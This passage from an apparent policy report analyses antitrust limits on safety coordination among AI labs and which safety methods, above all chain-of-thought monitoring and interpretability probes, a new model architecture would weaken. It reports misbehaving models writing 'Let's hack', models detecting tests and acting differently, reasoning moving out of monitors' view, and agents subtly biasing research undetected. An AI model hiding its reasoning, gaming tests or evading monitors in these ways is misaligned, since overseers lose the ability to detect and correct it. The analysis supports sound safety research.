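In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI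 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The complaint shows only what customers are willing to allege, and a court may well reject it. Public statements in favour of caution are very different from a secret deal. But the suit gives company lawyers a concrete reason to advise limiting cooperation, advice Toner had already heard about. It also makes Altman's position look riskier than when he took it, at least for work that affects release dates.

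The legal risk depends on what the companies tell each other. They already share information about distillation attacks by outsiders through the Frontier Model Forum. If one company warned another that models of a certain design tend to hide their reasoning, and attached the test results, it could fairly easily defend the warning as a safety measure. A promise to delay such a model if the other company delayed its own might do more for safety, but it would be much harder to defend because customers would lose a product they would have had under competition.

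Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance. The Chamber represents businesses, so its choice of experts may not be neutral. Still, guidance would solve a good part of the problem, because companies mainly need to know which exchanges are safe. An exemption broad enough to cover every useful exchange could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Guidance wouldn't stop private customers from suing, though it might make their cases harder to win.

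Even if the law were clear, developers would still have a commercial reason not to warn rivals about a new architecture. The warning would tell them that the architecture works, which may be the most valuable thing they could learn. A developer could instead tell a government agency, which could pass on the warning without naming the company. But the warning may be too vague to act on unless it describes the design, and describing the design would give every recipient a reason to try it.

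## Safety plans: which protections depend on today's designs

A company that copies a rival's new architecture has to check whether its own safety methods still work. Developers worked out most of those methods on transformers that write their reasoning in ordinary language. Some would work on almost any AI system, but others rely on features that a new design could remove. The table starts with the method that depends most on architecture.

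| Safety method | What would carry over | What would need rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Software that stores and scans text | The evidence itself, if the model no longer has to write its reasoning down |
| Interpreting internal activity | General techniques for reading a network's numbers | Each individual tool, and any explanation of how particular layers work |
| Training on human feedback | People's ratings, and ways of helping them judge answers | The training run, and in some designs part of the algorithm |
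| Testing behaviour | Most questions and tasks | Forecasts of future scores, and checks that the model isn't performing for the test |

### What Google DeepMind takes for granted

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published the assumptions behind its safety research in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Shah and colleagues planned for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assumed that companies would build it within the current paradigm, which they defined broadly. In this paradigm, developers use ever more compute and data, turn them into abilities through learning and search, and find algorithms that use them more efficiently. By that definition, the hybrids, state-space models and looped transformers that companies are testing all belong to the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues'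 examples of real alternatives were computer emulations of human brains and programs that hardly learn from data.

Shah and colleagues expected the current paradigm to last partly because its inputs could keep growing until 2030. They cited a study that found no technical barrier to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. A replacement would also start at a disadvantage, because companies have bought chips and engineers have learned skills for today's methods, and research on alternatives is riskier and slower to produce results. They knew of no alternative that came close to matching today's methods. They conceded that rising costs might push investors towards anything that promised the same abilities for less money. AMI Labs has since found backers for its alternative to language models, although it is probably still working within the paradigm as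 DeepMind defines it.

If progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of the plans would no longer be suitable, and Shah and colleagues wrote that they would "need to fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

DeepMind's approach also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general ability won't jump sharply as long as compute and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. But each model should be only somewhat better than the last, so researchers can test their methods on it and fix what fails before the next one arrives.

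A much more efficient architecture would strain that assumption, because ability would jump while compute and effort stayed the same. According to the figures Shah and colleagues cite, the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At those rates, a tenfold efficiency gain would deliver about eleven months of normal progress at once, which DeepMind could probably cope with. A 352-fold gain, the MIT group's estimate for the transformer, would deliver nearly two and a half years of progress.

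Some of DeepMind's decisions depend more directly on architecture. Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift, the risk that a model's aims change as it reasons and forms new concepts, partly because current architectures sacrifice some capacity for long sequential reasoning to train on many tokens in parallel. They thought that reasoning powerful enough to cause goal drift might not arise without significant changes to the architecture. A design without this trade-off would still belong to the current paradigm, but DeepMind would then have to address goal drift.

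### Reasoning that people can read

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the method most exposed to a new architecture. A second AI system reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of bad intent, so the developer can block or investigate an action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reports that models caught misbehaving often state their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers.

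The written reasoning is informative partly because a transformer can't solve hard problems without it. Information in the network passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so to build on a result from the last layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back in. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model has 100 layers that can each do one step. The model needs ten passes through its layers and has to write down an intermediate result after each of the first nine. Running every layer twice per pass reduces this to five passes and four intermediate results, and running every layer ten times lets the model finish in one pass and write only the answer.

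This explains why Korbak and colleagues worry about latent reasoning. They distinguish between a model that has to think in writing and one that tends to. Latent reasoning removes the need to write. The model may still tend to do so because it learns from human text, but a developer can't count on that if the model has a reason to hide something. Even today, a model could in principle write its necessary reasoning in words that mean something different to it than to its readers. Korbak and colleagues think this is uncommon because models learn to use words as people do.

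"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers build tests of how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results in system cards and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also suggests that a developer choosing an architecture without a readable chain of thought might consider whether to go ahead, and says the developer should explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model. This is a mild request. It doesn't cover models used only internally, and competitors and the public would read the explanation after the company had committed to the design.

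GPT-6 Astra was a test of this request. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model reasoned less in visible text, and noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that OpenAI's new techniques might make chain-of-thought monitoring difficult or impossible, but he was reacting to The Information's first report, before much was known about how far OpenAI had gone. OpenAI's published monitorability results showed that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but without a description of the architecture, outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from looping.

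Later measurements suggest that the decline is general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected. In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

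Astra's loops may have helped, but a model can improve at this without a new architecture. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some architectural changes and better pretraining both improved OpenAI models' reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated poor control as reassuring. AISI's December results show that recent models have more control when researchers ask for it, but they don't show how often models use it unprompted. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still expect more intelligent models to be harder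 to monitor.

A developer can't detect a drop in monitorability just by noticing that its models write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two Ouro looped models on eight tasks and compared runs with four and eight loops. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount with four loops as with eight, and changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in reasoning length.

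Training may preserve some of the monitorability that is being lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour, and monitorability improved even in models where it had already declined. The researchers don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or hold up in a model that tries to evade its monitor. This approach also needs a model that still writes some of its reasoning. For a model that doesn't, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate the first one's internal reasoning into text. A developer would then have to show that the translation was accurate.

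AISI also interviewed 25 experts from companies, government, universities and non-profits for a report published in May. They disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, according to the institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

### Reading a model's internal numbers

When a model doesn't write its reasoning down, researchers can look for it in the numbers that its layers produce. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect the list of numbers h that one layer produces for two kinds of text, such as honest and deceptive answers. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

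score = w · h + b

is high for one kind and low for the other. This recipe works for any network that produces such lists, but the fitted weights work for only one model. Another model arranges its numbers differently even if it has the same architecture, so a developer has to fit new probes anyway.

Researchers also have to work out where to look inside a new design. In a looped transformer, the numbers a layer computes may mean something different on each pass. In a linear-attention layer, much of what the model remembers is in the fixed-size table rather than in the numbers for the current token.

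A complete explanation of how a network works is tied much more closely to its architecture. Someone who has traced how attention heads copy a name from one sentence to another would have to start again on a model without those heads. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another was the need to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith et al., 2025).

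The new priorities should make this research easier to transfer to other designs, because a tool that only has to catch bad behaviour doesn't require an explanation of every layer. According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence. If a new architecture hid more of a model's reasoning, developers would have to rely on these tools more while also adapting them to the new design.

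A developer also needs a model's weights to use any of these methods, so it can probe a rival's open-weight model but can't check a closed one for reasoning that doesn't appear in its output.

### Training on people's judgements

Training on human feedback depends less on a network's internal design. People compare a model's answers, the developer turns their preferences into a reward score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shah and colleagues reason that AI systems will need an accurate signal of which actions are good as long as they use learning and search. When a model's work becomes too difficult for people to judge alone, the researchers want other AI systems to help, an approach they call amplified oversight. A company that changed its architecture could keep its ratings and its methods of judging answers, but it would have to train the new model with them and check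 the result.

Some designs would also need different mathematics. When a model writes from left to right, the probability of an answer y with n tokens is simply

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Common training methods raise or lower the probability of a model's answer. A text-diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling in its positions in many orders. Calculating the exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities for every order, so developers have to approximate it. This takes extra engineering but leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

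A model that keeps learning after its release is a harder case. *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, counted new forms of memory among the threats to oversight. Taylor explains in a longer summary that today's systems keep their long-term memories as text, so people can read them. Later systems might store memories as lists of numbers or change their own weights between conversations. Safety training would then apply to the model as released, and the developer would need to keep checking whether the training still worked. Such a model could still be a transformer, so a company watching for new architectures should also watch for new forms of memory.

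### Testing what a model does

Tests of behaviour depend least on architecture, because they need only a model's answers and actions. If the task is to find a security flaw in a program, a looped model and an ordinary one can take the same test. Security measures and access limits also work across architectures, since a password protects a file regardless of what kind of model tries to open it.

The experience that helps testers interpret a score wouldn't carry over to a new design. DeepMind sets test scores that signal a dangerous ability, and Shah and colleagues suggest forecasting when models will reach those scores so that protections are ready in time. Those forecasts extrapolate from earlier models and might not fit a new design. Testers may also underestimate an unfamiliar model because they haven't yet learned how to get the best results from it. If the model then appears incapable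 of something dangerous, the company may leave out a safeguard the model needs.

Behavioural tests also rely on the chain of thought more than they seem to. Some models recognise that they are being tested and change how they act, and researchers often discover this by reading the models' reasoning. An architecture that hid the reasoning would therefore weaken these tests, even if the questions stayed the same. Monitoring a deployed model's actions has a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues consider it a useful minimum when the harm is obvious, but not enough alone. It would miss an agent that slightly biased a long research project, because the bias might look like ordinary mistakes.

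In DeepMind's approach to misuse, Shah and colleagues assume that dangerous abilities will appear first in large models that a few companies control, so those companies can refuse harmful requests and limit who gets access. A much cheaper design would let more companies build models with the same abilities, and one careless company would be enough to make them available. DeepMind's technical safeguards could then prevent less harm, even if they all worked perfectly on the new architecture.

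### Why architecture has mattered little so far

Shlegeris thinks no public architecture change since GPT-1 has been important for understanding how AI might turn against its makers' intentions. He thinks much the same of other technical details, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. For his own work, he would rather know how companies train their reasoning models. For example, if developers reward a model for polite final answers, the model may also learn to make its private reasoning look polite.

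His view fits the record. Mixture of experts, new word-order settings and more efficient attention all changed what a model costs to run, but none removed the need to write down long reasoning. He limits the claim to designs that resemble the transformer, and he also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which names new architectures as a threat to monitoring. The two positions are compatible. Past changes mattered little because models still had to write down long reasoning, so a future change that removed that need could matter a lot.

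Wang and colleagues' results are an early sign that some changes are starting to affect it. A developer that wants to know whether a rival's design creates a new safety problem should therefore ask how many steps of reasoning the model can take without writing anything, and whether people can read its memory. The compute multiplier, which commercial rivals care about most, doesn't measure either of these.

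### When a rival announces a tenfold saving

Suppose a competitor announces an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute. A second developer last assessed the dangers of its own models when it trained one with 10²⁶ FLOP. It now copies the new design and trains another model with the same 10²⁶ FLOP, which should perform about as well as an old-style model trained with 10²⁷. Whether the company's own rules require a new assessment depends on what they measure:

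| Invented rule: reassess when ... | Does the new model trigger it? |
|---|---|
| training compute has grown fourfold | No, because compute hasn't changed |
| effective compute has grown fourfold | Yes, if the developer has measured the gain correctly |
| a test score passes a set level | Yes, if the model is capable enough and somebody runs the test |
| six months have passed | Only if the date happens to fall at the right time |

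Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed for the same performance. A rule based on it handles new architectures much better than one based on raw compute, but the developer has to estimate the gain from smaller experiments. If a new design's advantage grows with scale, those experiments will underestimate it. They might show a threefold gain when the full-scale gain is large enough to require a new assessment, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it didn't need one. A rule based on test results avoids this problem as long as the developer runs the tests during training and before its staff start using the model.

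The three largest American developers have each described safety work that this case would affect differently. DeepMind's 2025 approach relies on test scores, so it would respond to the new model's abilities whatever their cause, though the forecasts behind its preparations could be off by about a year. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe. If the new model reasoned without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI would have to rebuild part of that argument even if the model scored no higher on tests of dangerous skills.

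Anthropic has set itself safety goals with target dates. In February 2026, for example, it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October. Target dates make it easy to check whether a company has kept its word, but the company chooses them based on how fast it expects AI to progress. If a new architecture brought a year's progress at once, meeting a goal on schedule could be too late.

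The announcement alone wouldn't trigger any of the four rules in the table, because the second developer's models haven't changed yet. A simple additional rule would require a review whenever a company adopts a substantially different architecture, before it starts a large training run. The company could then check how well small trial models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues recommend. Small models can't do much difficult reasoning, written or unwritten, so the company would have to repeat the check as the full-size model trained.

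If a competitor releases a model with weak safeguards, another developer could argue for relaxing its own, since anyone who wanted dangerous help would go to the competitor. That argument has some force when the risk is misuse. It is much weaker when the risk is that a model might act against its developer's intentions, because a second such model adds danger however reckless the competitor was.

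A company would also struggle to show that a rival's system was riskier. It could test the rival model's capabilities, but it couldn't see most of the safeguards or examine the model's internal activity, and it would have a commercial reason to assume the worst. A rule that allowed weaker safeguards in response to a competitor should therefore require published evidence from independent testers, and should apply only to the particular danger that the competitor had already made available. An announcement of a tenfold saving in training costs wouldn't meet that standard, because it wouldn't show how the competitor will protect the model.
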